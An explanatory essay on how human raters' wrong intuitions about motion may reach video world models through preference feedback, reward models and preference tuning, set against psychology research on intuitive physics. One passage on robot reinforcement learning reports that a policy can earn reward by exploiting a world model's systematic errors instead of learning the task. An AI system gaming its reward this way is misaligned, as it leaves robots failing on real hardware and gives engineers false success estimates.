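# Human raters' errors about physics and the training of video world models

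## How human judgments of realism train a video world model

A world model is a computer model that predicts how a scene will develop, such as what will happen on a kitchen table after a robot arm's next movement. Many recent world models are video generators, which produce their predictions as clips. Developers first train the generator on a very large collection of video, and many then adjust it using the judgments of raters, people paid or recruited to assess generated clips. Raters have spent their lives watching things fall, roll and collide, but they still have some mistaken expectations about motion. Psychologists have documented these mistakes and found that different people tend to make the same ones. If raters prefer a clip in which a ball falls too slowly, training may push the generator toward slow falls. No known study traces such a mistake from a rater into a finished model,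 so arguments for or against this concern have to combine separate pieces of evidence.

### What wrong motion costs a robot

Wrong motion does the most obvious damage in robotics. A robot's policy is the program that turns camera images and instructions into movements. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026), a technical report on a family of world models, supports training policies in simulated worlds because training on real hardware is slow, expensive and possibly dangerous. Engineers have long used physics simulators, which compute motion from equations, but these rely on simplifications and don't handle cloth and other soft objects well.

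*Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) sorts the uses of video models in robotics into four groups. A video model can produce demonstrations for a robot to imitate. It can replace the real environment during reinforcement learning, or training by trial, error and reward. Engineers can use it to estimate how often a finished policy will succeed, and a robot can use it to compare possible futures before it moves. The survey lists violations of physics, such as objects that vanish or deform impossibly, among the main obstacles to these uses.

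*GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a convincing clip may be wrong about whether a grasp holds or where an object goes after contact. Success rates estimated inside the model then diverge from those on the real robot, and a policy that works in the generated world may fail outside it. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes a world model whose clip left a cup hanging in the air after the gripper let go. A viewer would recognize this as a glitch, but a policy trained on the clip could learn that dropping cups is harmless.

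Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it reinforces whatever earns reward. *WoVR* (2026) warns that a policy trained on faulty predictions can earn reward by exploiting the model's systematic errors instead of getting better at the task. Testing has a similar weakness. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that physically infeasible actions may appear to succeed in a video simulator.

An object that falls too slowly is harder to spot than a cup hanging in the air. A ball released from rest two metres above the floor lands after about 0.64 seconds, ignoring air resistance. If a clip shows the same drop taking 0.9 seconds, its effective gravity (the downward acceleration calculated from the height and fall time) is about 4.9 metres per second squared, half the real value. A robot that learned to catch in a simulated world with this gravity would close its hand about a quarter of a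 second late.

### From one choice to a tuned generator

Suppose a developer gives a generator the prompt "a rubber ball drops two metres onto a wooden floor" and gets two clips. In clip A the ball lands after 0.64 seconds, which matches the physical ground truth, meaning the motion that physical law, a measurement or a simulator gives for the scene. In clip B it lands after 0.9 seconds. A rater finds B more natural and picks it. The dataset records the prompt, the two clips and the rater's choice, but not the fall times or the rater's reason. Developers call such choices, along with scores for single clips, preference feedback.

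Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a full pipeline of this kind in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*. They collected 16,000 prompts, ran them through 12 text-to-video generators to get 108,000 clips, and paired the clips into 182,000 comparisons. Professional annotators marked each pair "A wins", "tie" or "B wins" separately for visual quality, motion quality and fit to the prompt. Three annotators judged each sample independently, and a further reviewer settled any disagreements.

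Raters are too slow and too expensive to sit inside a training loop that keeps producing new clips. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second network that predicts which clip raters would favour. It takes in a clip, usually with its prompt, and puts out a score, r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry rule:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))

The chance that a rater picks clip A over clip B depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give each clip a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives A about a 73% chance, and a lead of three points about 95%. Adding ten points to every clip's score doesn't change these chances, so the scores have no natural zero. To fit the reward model, developers adjust it until it assigns high probability to the choices raters made. If 70 out of 100 raters pick clip B, the one with the slow ball,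 the best fit for that pair puts B about 0.85 points above A.

Fall time appears nowhere in the rule. A reward model can become sensitive to it, but only by way of what raters chose.

Liu and colleagues use an extended version that adds ties as a third outcome. Under their settings, two clips with equal scores tie two times in three, and each wins one time in six. The extension keeps the reward model from assigning very different scores to clips that raters found equally good.

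Then comes preference tuning, the further training of the generator so that its clips score higher. In the reinforcement-learning form, the generator produces clips, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the generator to make high-scoring clips more likely. Pushed hard enough, this would favour whatever strange clips the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the original generator, and the quantity to maximise becomes

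average r − β × KL(tuned generator, original generator)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the weight of this penalty. If clips like B score well, the tuned generator makes more of them, as far as the penalty allows.

Direct preference optimization trains the generator on the compared pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the clip the rater chose and lowers that of the other, both relative to the original generator. Most current video generators start from noise and remove it step by step, which makes the probability of a finished clip hard to compute. In practice, the method therefore compares how accurately the model removes noise from each clip.

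World models for robots go through this process too. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) presents Cosmos-Predict2.5, an earlier NVIDIA model. Its developers tuned it by reinforcement learning with rewards from VideoAlign, the reward model from the project with the 182,000 comparisons. They checked that stage by comparing reward scores before and after it and by having people vote between clips from the two versions, so both checks depend on how clips look to people.

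*Cosmos 3* describes a different method for the image-to-video version of the later model: supervised fine-tuning, which is ordinary further training on chosen examples. The examples included filtered video from the original training data, 1,000 hand-picked videos and about 20,000 synthetic clips. Human taste influences the model through the selection of these examples, without a reward model.

### How common the ratings are, and what they cover

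*Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys post-training, the adjustment of a video generator after its first large-scale training. It lists 39 preference-based and reinforcement-learning methods, of which four are from 2024, 29 from 2025 and six from 2026.

Not all the methods on the list use human ratings, though. Some build their preference pairs automatically. One ranks clips with a scoring program, and another takes real videos as the winners and deliberately damaged copies as the losers. Others compute rewards from measured or simulated motion. Li and colleagues also call the classic recipe, with an explicit reward model and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, relatively uncommon in video, because stable rewards for long clips are hard to design. However, *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), which proposes an alternative, states that existing approaches typically rely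 on reward models built from human preference data, and describes such data as narrow in coverage and biased. Commercial developers also collect this data. *Seedance 1.0* (2025) describes human preference labels on pairs of clips and three reward models, one for basic qualities such as stable structure and fit to the prompt, one for motion and one for aesthetics. The use of human ratings is probably routine but not universal, though the survey gives no figure for the share of generators that raters have helped to tune.

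Raters influence how models are evaluated as well as how they are tuned. According to Li and colleagues, researchers widely reuse reward models as evaluators, and human evaluation remains the reference standard for visual realism and overall preference. The standards of automated judges, programs that score a clip's plausibility in place of a person, also often come from human scores. Developers can therefore train a generator on one set of human impressions and test it against another.

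The survey sorts the aims of post-training into four groups:

- following instructions
- staying consistent over time, so that a face or a jacket doesn't change halfway through
- motion quality and physical plausibility
- visual appeal and safety

Physics makes up half of one group, and less than that in the guidelines that Liu and colleagues gave their annotators. Their motion quality criterion covers six points: stability from frame to frame, agreement with "natural physical laws", pleasing movement that isn't stiff, clean edges during motion, motion that is easy to identify, and enough movement to avoid a still scene. Annotators give each pair a single verdict covering all six. A rater who picks the slow ball for motion quality may have found its fall more lifelike, its outline cleaner, or its movement easier to follow, and the label is the same in each case.

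Researchers can ask raters about physics directly. Bansal, Peng and colleagues (2025) did so in *VIDEOPHY-2* for a benchmark, a standard test for comparing generators. Their 12 annotators, recruited online and admitted after a qualification test, watched each clip without seeing its prompt and rated its physical commonsense from 1 to 5. They also marked whether the clip followed or violated particular rules, such as that a ball should go down, or whether it was impossible to tell from the clip. Bansal and colleagues justify using lay annotators by saying that people can often judge physical likelihood from experience, without formal physics education, but the accuracy of the ratings depends on how often people judge correctly.

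### Bias, error and tolerance

Raters base such judgments on intuitive physics, people's untaught expectations about how objects move and interact. Many of these expectations are correct, such as that solid objects don't pass through each other and that a cup falls when someone lets go of it. Some hold only in certain cases. For example, people expect a dropped object to fall straight down, which it does if the person holding it is standing still but not if that person is running.

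Reward misspecification is a gap between what the training signal rewards and what the designers want. Whether a rater's preference for the slow ball counts as misspecification depends on what the generator is for. A company that sells clips to advertisers wants falls that look right, which raters can judge well. A robotics team wants falls that take the right amount of time, so the same 182,000 labels could suit the company but mislead the team. Li and colleagues see a general problem of this sort in video rewards, which tend to favour sharp, stable pictures and often miss physical errors such as sliding or objects that pass into each other.

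Human judgment can depart from the physical ground truth in several ways, which have different remedies. The ball example, with invented numbers, can illustrate all of them.

Random error differs from rater to rater and from trial to trial. A rater may blink at the moment of impact, click the wrong button, or give an answer they would change the next day. These errors can favour either clip, so they largely cancel when developers average many judgments. The spread of the average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent judgments, so averaging judgments from a hundred raters gives a tenth of the spread of a single rater's judgment.

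Shared bias is an error that most raters make in the same direction. If most people expect a two-metre fall to last 0.9 seconds, most of them will choose clip B, the slower fall, and adding a thousand raters will only make the wrong answer look more certain. Calling in another reviewer when annotators disagree doesn't help much either, because annotators with the same wrong expectation will usually agree. A reward model that fits these choices well scores the slow fall higher, which rewards the video model for slowing the ball down during preference tuning.

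Tolerance is the range of physically different motions that people accept as natural. Suppose raters are equally content with any fall that takes between 0.55 and 0.8 seconds. If they see one clip with a 0.64-second fall and another with a 0.75-second fall, they have no preference between the falls, and an honest rater marks a tie. Adding raters doesn't help, because their judgments contain no information about which fall time is more accurate. Unlike a shared bias, tolerance does not push the generator toward a particular wrong value. The fall time stays where earlier training put it, or shifts because of something else in the clip. For example, if the 0.75-second version has sharper floorboards, raters who have to give one overall verdict will choose it for the floorboards.

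## Three views on whether raters' errors reach the model

Tuning a video generator on human choices could damage its physics, improve it, or barely change it, depending on what raters perceive. On the shared-error view, people have the same wrong expectations about motion, and training on their choices copies those errors into the model. On the good-judge view, people judge visible motion well, so their judgment is the best measure available. On the weak-signal view, raters mostly miss physical errors or react to picture quality, so their ratings contain little information about physics, accurate or not. Much of the psychological research behind these views predates generated video, and conclusions about training are usually inferred from findings about perception.

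### The shared-error view

The psychologist Paolo Bozzi began the study of intuitive physics in the late 1950s, according to Vicovaro's *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* (2023), a review of the field. Bozzi studied pendulums and objects moving down ramps, and found that the motion people saw as most natural differed from the physically correct motion. He concluded that the visual system has its own laws, independent of physical laws. If so, a rater who picks the more natural-looking of two clips is applying the laws of vision, regardless of what the developers intended.

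Michael McCloskey's *Intuitive Physics* (Scientific American, 1983) presents his naive impetus theory, which holds that people think setting an object in motion gives it an internal force, or impetus, and that the object slows and stops as this runs out. Under Newton's first law, a moving object keeps its speed and direction until a force changes them. A book pushed across a table stops because of friction, but someone who believes in impetus also expects it to stop, so everyday experience rarely corrects the belief. A puck on smooth ice is a better test because it slides much farther. A rater who believes in impetus might prefer a clip in which the puck stops too soon.

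*Towards a Pre-Newtonian Intuitive Physics of Object Collisions* extends the idea to collisions. People tend to think that two colliding objects exert unequal forces on each other, but in Newtonian physics the forces are equal and opposite. The paper proposes that people reason about collisions with an impetus-based model.

Vicovaro attributes many of these errors to overgeneralization, in which people apply lessons from handling objects to situations where they don't hold. Someone who kicks a ball feels it resist, sees it go faster after a harder kick, and watches it roll to a stop. People then expect an object that strikes another to act like the foot. The education researcher Andrea diSessa called the underlying rule "force as a mover". Under this rule, an object moves in the direction of a force at a speed proportional to it. In Newtonian physics, force determines acceleration instead.

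The rule leads to mistakes about falling balls and balls on ramps. A steel ball presses harder on the hand than a polystyrene ball of the same size, so people expect it to fall much faster. Gravity does pull harder on the steel ball, but its greater mass also makes it harder to accelerate, and without air the two effects cancel exactly. A steeper stretch of ramp gives a stronger pull along the surface, so people expect a ball to move fastest where the ramp is steepest. Without friction, its speed is proportional to the square root of the height it has lost, however steep the ramp is at that point.

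The argument from these errors to a faulty generator has four premises:

1. For some kinds of motion, most people's expectations are wrong in the same direction.
2. These expectations affect how natural a motion looks, as well as what people say about diagrams.
3. Raters of generated clips favour the motion that looks more natural.
4. Preference tuning makes the generator produce more of what raters favour.

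Vicovaro argues for the second premise, citing experiments in which people judged realistic animations of falling balls. The overgeneralization account also supports the first premise, since nearly everyone has held and kicked things and could have learned the same wrong lessons. The premises about raters and tuning come from outside this line of research. Vicovaro discusses neural networks only as possible models of how children learn physics, so the claim that raters would pass these errors to a generator is an inference.

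Psychologists also disagree about how organised the errors are. McCloskey compared people's beliefs to a scientific theory with general principles, while diSessa saw them as small, loosely connected pieces of knowledge, each tied to a few situations. If McCloskey is right, a reward model could learn one consistent wrong rule from ratings of many different scenes. On diSessa's account, the errors are more likely to vary by situation, appearing for a ball on a ramp but not for a child on a slide.

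### The good-judge view

Sanborn, Mansinghka and Griffiths (2013) proposed the "noisy Newton" framework in *Reconciling Intuitive Physics and Newtonian Mechanics for Colliding Objects*. According to this framework, people use the correct laws of motion in their judgments, even if they can't state them. They make errors because they perceive speeds and distances imprecisely and are unsure of hidden properties such as mass.

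Take a head-on collision between objects a and b, with velocities u before the impact and v after it. The ratio of their masses is

m_a / m_b = (u_b − v_b) / (v_a − u_a)

Suppose object a moves at 4 metres per second and hits object b, which is at rest. Afterwards a moves at 1 metre per second and b at 3. The formula gives (0 − 3)/(1 − 4) = 1, so the masses are equal. A viewer who applies the formula correctly but misperceives b's final speed as 2 metres per second gets two thirds, and wrongly concludes that b is heavier.

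Sanborn and colleagues assume that people allow for such uncertainty by Bayes' rule:

P(state | observation) ∝ P(observation | state) × P(state)

The viewer weighs each possible combination of masses and velocities by how well it would explain the imprecise observation and by how likely it seemed beforehand. The viewer gives no weight to combinations that break Newton's laws.

In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) developed a related idea, the intuitive physics engine. In *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference*, Smith, Hamrick and colleagues describe it as a mental version of the software that moves objects in video games. The engine advances a scene step by step, with some randomness, and so produces a range of possible futures.

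Supporters of these accounts attribute the classic errors to how people were tested. Smith and colleagues point out that the experiments typically used abstract diagrams or asked people to explain principles, and suggest that such tasks may engage a separate cognitive system. Smith, Battaglia and Vul's *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* notes that people are often very accurate when they predict the paths of billiard balls or judge whether a tower will stand. *Rolling Motion Along an Incline* attributes errors to displays that provide very little information, and says people judge complex scenes well when they have the right information. A rater watching a clip has more information than a student looking at a diagram.

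If errors are mostly random, averaging removes most of them. In the earlier example of a two-metre drop, the fall takes the correct 0.64 seconds in clip A and 0.9 seconds in clip B. Suppose raters know how long the fall should take but misjudge each clip's fall time by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds. If each rater picks the clip that seems closer to the correct time, about 71 in 100 will choose A. A reward model fitted to these choices scores A about 0.9 points higher than B, and preference tuning then favours the correct fall.

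Errors can still be systematic under the noisy Newton account. Sanborn and colleagues developed it partly to explain systematic biases, such as the tendency to think that the object moving before a collision is the heavier one. Viewers with similar eyesight and prior expectations could all err in the same direction. Smith and Vul's *Sources of uncertainty in intuitive physics* also reports that expectations about where objects end up bias people's predictions. Battaglia and colleagues, as quoted by Smith and colleagues, expect the mental engine to "favor speed and generality over the degree of precision needed in engineering problems". Such an engine may be precise enough for stacking dishes but not for training a robot to catch.

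The case for human judgment also depends on how well the alternatives work. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) write in *Physion-Eval* that "human judgment remains the gold standard" for evaluating physical realism in generated video. They concluded this after comparing trained annotators with automated judges, which often missed errors or invented explanations for them. They also note that methods based on tracking objects don't extend to fluids or fire, which people can judge by eye.

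The full argument is that people have roughly correct expectations about visible motion, most of their remaining errors are random, and no other method judges so many kinds of scene as well. The conclusion is that developers should use human judgments to evaluate generators and can reasonably train on them too. The conclusion about training goes beyond what Zhang and colleagues claim. They hope that their annotations will help generators improve, but their annotators had science or engineering degrees, went through six training sessions, and could replay clips in slow motion. An ordinary rater's single choice between two clips contains far less information. Zhang and colleagues also call judgments of physical realism "inherently subjective".

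Some developers test a reward model by whether it agrees with people. *WorldPhy* (2026), a paper on world models for robots, checked its reward model against human ratings of 200 videos and human choices within 100 pairs. Such a check shows whether the reward model judges as people do, so it can't reveal an error that the raters share.

### The weak-signal view

Much of the case for the weak-signal view appears in *PHYPROBE* (2026), which introduces an automated judge of physical consistency. It draws on earlier perception research to argue that people reliably notice obvious violations of physics but overlook subtle ones. A viewer who spots a ball passing through a table may not notice that another ball falls ten per cent too slowly.

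The paper adds that physical errors often occur together with other visual faults, so annotators respond to overall quality. If a hand melts into the cup it is holding, a low score may reflect the ugly picture as much as the impossible contact. Absolute ratings also drift as generators improve. A clip that scored four out of five when most clips were poor might score two a year later, even though its physics is the same. Drift affects choices between two clips less, and *PHYPROBE* treats such comparisons as more tolerant of noise than absolute scores.

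These premises imply that a physics rating may carry little information about physics. *PHYPROBE* warns that automated evaluators trained on such annotations inherit their noise and drift. The warning plausibly applies to reward models, which also learn from human judgments, but the paper does not extend it to generators tuned on ratings. Its position is also milder than the strongest form of the weak-signal view, since it calls human annotations "the most reliable ground truth" for physical consistency and uses them in training.

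Other developers have similar concerns. *PhysLoop* (2026) instructs raters not to let a video's attractive appearance raise its physical-plausibility score, but they may still do so. *Phase-aware video generation for physics-grounded dynamics and interactions* (2026) describes its ratings as measures of perceived plausibility, "not physical ground truth".

On this view, tuning changes the physics only by accident, as when raters choose a clip because its picture is sharper. A slowly falling ball moves less between frames, so a generator may draw it more sharply. So slow falls in a tuned model would not be enough to confirm the shared-error view.

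### Where the views part

Each view could be right about a different kind of motion. Raters may be good judges of a cup that hangs in the air, share an error about how fast a heavy ball falls, and miss a small change in a puck's speed. The disagreement is about five questions.

1. Do the errors survive watching motion? Vicovaro holds that many do, while Smith and colleagues link the classic errors mainly to diagrams and abstract questions. Errors that appear only on paper can't affect a rater's choice between clips. Skill at handling real objects doesn't settle the matter either, because people may catch a ball at the right moment and still misjudge which fall looks natural. Raters only judge.

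2. Do the errors share a direction, and do enough raters share them? If 45 raters in 100 prefer the wrong motion and 55 the right one, the reward model still scores the right one higher, though only by about 0.2 points. In some of the classic experiments that Vicovaro reviews, about half of the participants made the error, which would leave the vote close to a tie. Intara and Gureckis, in *Estimating Intuitive Physical Parameters Using Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, look for the direction by having people choose repeatedly between animations with different gravity, without assuming that the real value looks most natural.

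3. What do raters of generated video respond to? Psychologists usually vary one or two features of a simple scene. Raters of a generated clip often give one verdict on many features at once, so a mistaken belief about gravity matters only if it can still tip that verdict.

4. Does training carry the errors over? The reward model has to detect the motion that raters preferred, and the generator has to produce enough variation for training to select from. A shared error could fade at either stage, or grow if the generator keeps pushing toward a higher score. The psychological experiments can't settle this, since they involve no training.

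5. Can physical measurement do better? *RDPO* (2025) treats real footage as the "gold standard" for motion and builds its training pairs without human labels, which it describes as especially onerous to collect for physics. But footage of one real event doesn't provide a score for every other way the event could have gone, and tracking methods have trouble with fluids. Even biased raters may be the best judges available for spilled milk, while for a dropped ball a program can measure the fall time directly.

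## Whether wrong beliefs about motion survive watching it

The best-known errors in intuitive physics come from tests on paper. McCloskey, Caramazza and Green gave 47 students diagrams of balls moving along curves and asked them to draw where each ball would go once nothing was making it curve. The right answer is always a straight line. According to *Naive physics*, a 1980 report in The Christian Science Monitor, 33% of the students drew a curved path for a ball leaving a C-shaped tube, 51% for a ball leaving a spiral tube, and 30% for a ball that had been whirled on a string. Of the 47 students, 32 had taken at least one physics course. In interviews, some said that the tube or the string gave the ball a curving "momentum" that would eventually wear off.

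If raters chose between clips strictly by these beliefs, 67 out of 100 would still pick the straight exit from the C-shaped tube, but they would split almost evenly on the spiral tube.

About as many people hold the straight-down belief, which is that a ball released by a carrier moving horizontally will drop vertically. About half of the participants in McCloskey, Washburn and Felch (1983) predicted this. The ball actually keeps the carrier's forward speed as it falls, so it follows a parabola and lands further along. Vicovaro's *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* describes a follow-up in which people walked in a straight line carrying a ball and tried to drop it onto a target on the floor. About half let go directly above the target and missed. At a walking speed of 1.5 metres per second, a ball that falls one metre lands almost 70 centimetres past the point of release.

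A rater has an easier job than any of these people, because the clip shows the path and the rater only has to notice whether it looks right.

### Errors that motion corrects

Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985), in *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, asked adults to choose among possible paths for the ball in the curved-tube problem. Some saw the ball moving, and others saw still pictures of the same paths. Those who saw motion chose the straight exit more often. No man who saw the ball move preferred the kind of curved path that impetus theory predicts, though some men who saw still pictures did. Some women who saw motion still chose a curve, but among women who saw still pictures, a curve was the most common choice. Physics lessons didn't account for the difference between men and women. Telling people to imagine the ball moving didn't improve their answers to the still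 pictures, so they seem to have needed to see the motion.

The cut-pendulum problem shows why watching a motion might help people correct wrong beliefs about it. People are asked to draw the path of a pendulum's weight after the string is cut at the top of its swing. The weight is momentarily at rest there, so it falls straight down. Most people who get this wrong draw a parabola, as if the weight were still swinging. Proffitt and Kaiser (1991), in *Observer Properties for Understanding Dynamical Displays*, report that people who see the parabola animated recognize it as impossible. People don't expect a stationary object to fly sideways, and the animation shows them that the weight has stopped, which they would have to work out for themselves on paper.

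These results favour the good-judge view, but with limits. Kaiser, Proffitt and colleagues (1992), in *Influence of animation on dynamical judgments*, concluded that animation brings out accurate intuitions only when the physics depends on a single dimension of information and the display leaves the information about movement intact. Proffitt and Gilden (1989), in *Understanding natural dynamics*, had proposed that people can use only one salient dimension when they judge how forces and masses shape a motion, which would explain the limit to a single dimension. One dimension is enough for a dropped ball or a cut pendulum, because only the position of the object's centre of mass at each moment matters. For anything that spins, rolls or changes shape, how its mass is spread out matters too.

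Rolling wheels make a good example. A wheel that rolls down a slope of angle θ without slipping accelerates at

a = g sin θ / (1 + I/mr²)

Here m is the wheel's mass, r its radius, and I its moment of inertia, which measures how far the mass lies from the axle. For a solid disk I/mr² is one half, and for a thin rim it is one, whatever the mass or radius. The rim therefore takes about 15% longer than the disk to reach the bottom. Proffitt and Kaiser describe a study in which people saw pairs of wheels and predicted which would reach the bottom first. The participants were unsure whether mass or radius mattered, but mostly agreed that the spread of the mass did not, even though it is the only one of the three that affects the time.

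Watching the motion didn't help viewers judge an animated satellite whose solar panels opened or closed as it spun. With no outside force, the product of moment of inertia and spin rate stays constant, so opening the panels slows the spin, just as a skater slows by stretching out both arms. Viewers saw the panels open and the satellite then spin at one of several rates, and judged whether the result was natural or needed some unseen force. They objected only when the satellite stopped or reversed. They found it as natural as the correct version when it kept its old speed, slowed by the wrong amount or even sped up. Most raters would probably accept a generated video of a skater who spins more slowly after pulling in their arms.

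Experience and training don't seem to help much with quick judgments of this sort. In a repeat of the research on wheels and gyroscopes, twenty high school physics teachers had immediate intuitions no better than students', although they could solve the problems given time and paper. Developers who recruit raters with physics degrees may gain little unless they also give those raters time to calculate.

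The evidence on collisions is mixed. In *Observers’ sensitivity to dynamic anomalies in collisions*, Kaiser and Proffitt (1987) found that viewers were competent at telling natural collisions from physically impossible ones, both with ordinary friction and with none, as in a weightless room. But according to Proffitt and Kaiser, when people have to say which of two colliding balls is heavier, they assume either that the ball moving faster afterwards is lighter or that the one that bounces back is. When these two rules of thumb disagree, people do no better than chance. The first result matters more for most raters because they never have to estimate a mass. The exception is a collision where the clip makes the masses obvious, such as one between a bowling ball and a table tennis ball.

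In Vicovaro's own experiments, people were less likely to see unequal forces in a collision with realistic three-dimensional spheres that seemed to be made of particular materials than with abstract shapes. The tendency didn't vanish, but ratings of naturalness came closer to Newton's laws. Familiarity can have a similar effect even without motion. Vicovaro cites a study in which people predicted the path of water from a curved hose more accurately than that of a ball from a curved tube, although the physics is the same. Generated clips usually show recognizable objects and materials, so raters may judge motion more accurately than people who watched squares and circles in a laboratory.

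Block towers are often used to show the same advantage. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum showed people realistic simulated towers and asked how stable they were. People's answers agreed well with the predictions of the researchers' model, the "intuitive physics engine". Vicovaro lists experiments on liquids, collisions and objects in flight that found similar agreement. A rater with this ability should object to a clip in which a badly overbalanced tower stays up.

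Ludwin-Peery and colleagues (2021) asked people for the most probable final state of a collapsed tower and found that they judged by visual resemblance. This suggests that raters might accept any heap that looks like a collapsed tower, even if the blocks could not have landed there, though the experiment didn't test that directly. It does show that agreement with a physical model on one question about a tower doesn't guarantee physical reasoning on another.

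### Errors that stay on the screen

McCloskey, Washburn and Felch also showed people videos and animations of an object falling from a moving carrier. About half said that it fell straight down, which appears to be the same error as in the paper test. The researchers attributed this to the carrier, which distorts how the path looks. If air resistance is negligible, the object stays directly below the carrier until it lands, so anyone who judges its path against the carrier sees a vertical drop.

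However, these viewers were describing a path, while a rater judges whether a path looks right. *Infants Sensitivity to Effects of Gravity on Visible Object Motion* cites work by Kaiser and colleagues in which an object dropped from a moving carrier looked natural to adults only if it followed a parabola. Both findings can be true, because someone who sees the real parabola as a vertical drop, and expects a vertical drop, will approve of the real parabola. That rater picks the right clip despite the wrong belief, so the choice does no harm in training. A written checklist is riskier, because if it asks whether the object kept moving forward as it fell, half of the annotators might answer "no" about a correct clip.

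The clearest case of a wrong belief that survives animation concerns marbles on curved ramps. In Rohrer's *Misconceptions About Incline Speed for Nonlinear Slopes* (2002), college students predicted how identical marbles would run down ramps of different shapes. Most thought that the shorter path must be the quicker one, and most tied a marble's speed to the steepness of the ramp instead of the height it has lost. A marble that starts from rest and rolls without slipping has a speed of

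v = √(10gh/7)

after descending a height h. Imagine a ramp that drops 80 centimetres steeply and then another 20 centimetres along a gentle stretch. The marble reaches the end of the steep part at about 3.3 metres per second and the end of the gentle part at about 3.7. It never slows down. Someone who ties speed to steepness expects it to brake as soon as the ramp flattens.

Rohrer (2003), in *The Natural Appearance of Unnatural Incline Speed*, then ran two experiments in which students watched animations of a marble descending either as Newtonian physics requires or at speeds that followed the slope, and rated how natural the motion looked. They rated the wrong version as more natural. Their task was very close to a video rater's, the error has a definite direction, and according to Vicovaro most participants shared it. A generator tuned on such ratings would learn to slow marbles down wherever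 a ramp levels off. Rohrer also notes that the result is unusual, because motion based on virtually all the other false beliefs known at the time looked unnatural when animated.

In an earlier study of straight slopes, Bozzi projected a square sliding down an inclined plane and asked people to choose the most natural frictionless motion from several alternatives. A frictionless object gains speed steadily all the way down, but Bozzi's observers preferred a square that sped up at first and then moved at constant speed. They also preferred larger squares to go faster. Hecht later showed people computer-generated wheels rolling down a slope and found that they tolerated wrong motions rather than preferring one. They judged the wheels equally natural under very different laws of acceleration and mostly ignored the rotation.

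*Rolling Motion Along an Incline* attributes all of these findings, including Rohrer's, to sparse displays, since people easily catch real balls that roll down slopes. Ceccarelli and colleagues built a better display, in which fifteen adults wearing 3D glasses saw a ball 13.5 centimetres across on a sloping plank, inside a life-sized virtual copy of the laboratory with three human figures for scale. A solid ball rolling on a slope of angle θ accelerates at 5/7 × g sin θ. The ball moved as it would on a slope of 19, 39 or 60 degrees, accelerating at about 2.3, 4.4 or 6.1 metres per second squared, but the plank often started at an angle that didn't match. Participants tilted it one degree at a time and watched again until the motion looked natural.

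People were rather accurate at adjusting the plank's tilt. They did best when it started at the correct angle and worse when it started far from it, perhaps because they stopped adjusting once the motion looked acceptable. In a second experiment, people adjusted the acceleration instead, with similar results. A third experiment used a different procedure for changing the tilt and never started the plank at the correct angle, and people were still generally accurate.

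This is decent evidence that Bozzi's preference depends partly on a poor display. It doesn't undermine Rohrer's result, because every slope in the experiment was straight. Steepness never changes on a straight slope, so a person who wrongly ties speed to steepness has no reason to expect the ball to slow down. The participants also worked differently from raters. They made an average of 23 adjustments before settling on an answer, with a view that filled most of their visual field, whereas a rater watches a flat clip a few times.

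A pendulum one metre long takes about 2.0 seconds to swing across and back if the swings are small. In Bozzi's experiments, observers found pendulums most natural when they swung more slowly than they should. Vicovaro says that a later study by Pittenger partially supported this. If the finding holds for generated video, raters would favour pendulums that swing too slowly, as they favoured the slow rubber ball in the invented example, although no one has shown that people treat the two motions alike.

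### Balls that speed up in mid-air

The same researchers tested people's beliefs about throws on paper, with a crude animation and with a better one. A thrown ball is fastest as it leaves the hand, or as it reaches the catcher if it comes down lower. Nothing pushes it forward during the flight. Hecht and Bertamini (2000), in *Understanding Projectile Acceleration*, asked 176 undergraduates what happens to the ball's speed, and 47% chose answers in which it keeps speeding up after release. In a second group of 48 students, most of them on a sports degree, the figure was 40%, and regular ball players did no better than the rest. Of 84 psychology students who answered before seeing a drawing of the throw, 54% said the ball would first speed up and then slow down.

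For the first animation, 11 students watched a stick figure throw a ball across a flat screen to another stick figure. They could replay the throw, and they rated it from 0 (unnatural) to 12 (natural). The ball's horizontal speed either stayed constant, as it should without air resistance, or changed at some point during the flight. For flat throws, launched at 10 degrees, viewers found a ball that sped up soon after release more natural than one with constant horizontal speed. For throws at 45 degrees, they found constant horizontal speed more natural. They also found it fairly natural for a ball to slow down just before the catch, possibly because they knew the catcher was about to stop it.

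This seems like a second case alongside Rohrer's ramps, but it can't show that anyone preferred a wrong throw to a right one. Hecht and Bertamini altered gravity to suit the speed of the ball, so that every throw would fit the same space on the screen. In the flat throws it ranged from 1.4 to 5.6 metres per second squared, when the real value is about 9.8. They justify the change by saying that people are insensitive to differences in gravitational acceleration, but the viewers still had no physically correct flat throw to choose.

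The second animation used a jointed three-dimensional figure, perspective, a launch angle of 22.5 degrees and the correct gravity. Nine students rated throws into a vat. This time the correct throw got the highest average rating, and a ball that sped up just after release came second. Seven students rated the correct throw highest, and two of those seven marked down all the wrong versions equally. The other two students gave their top ratings to the ball that sped up. A reward model trained on these ratings would favour the correct throw. Hecht and Bertamini suspect that the launch angle explains much of the change, since a flat throw needs an unusually hard push to reach its target. With so few viewers and so many differences between the displays, it is difficult to tell whether they are right.

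There is stronger evidence that viewers tolerate odd throws. Hecht and Bertamini gave 96 students drawings of 12 flight paths to rate from 1 to 10. True parabolas scored well, but so did arcs of circles and sine curves. Even a path from a sixteenth-century artillery manual, in which a cannonball climbs in a straight line, rounds a bend and drops vertically, scored far above the bottom of the scale. In 2012 and 2014, Vicovaro and colleagues did similar tests with animations of people throwing, made using motion capture. They substantially changed the thrower's movement and the ball's flight, and observers didn't notice, even though the scenes were realistic and should have been familiar.

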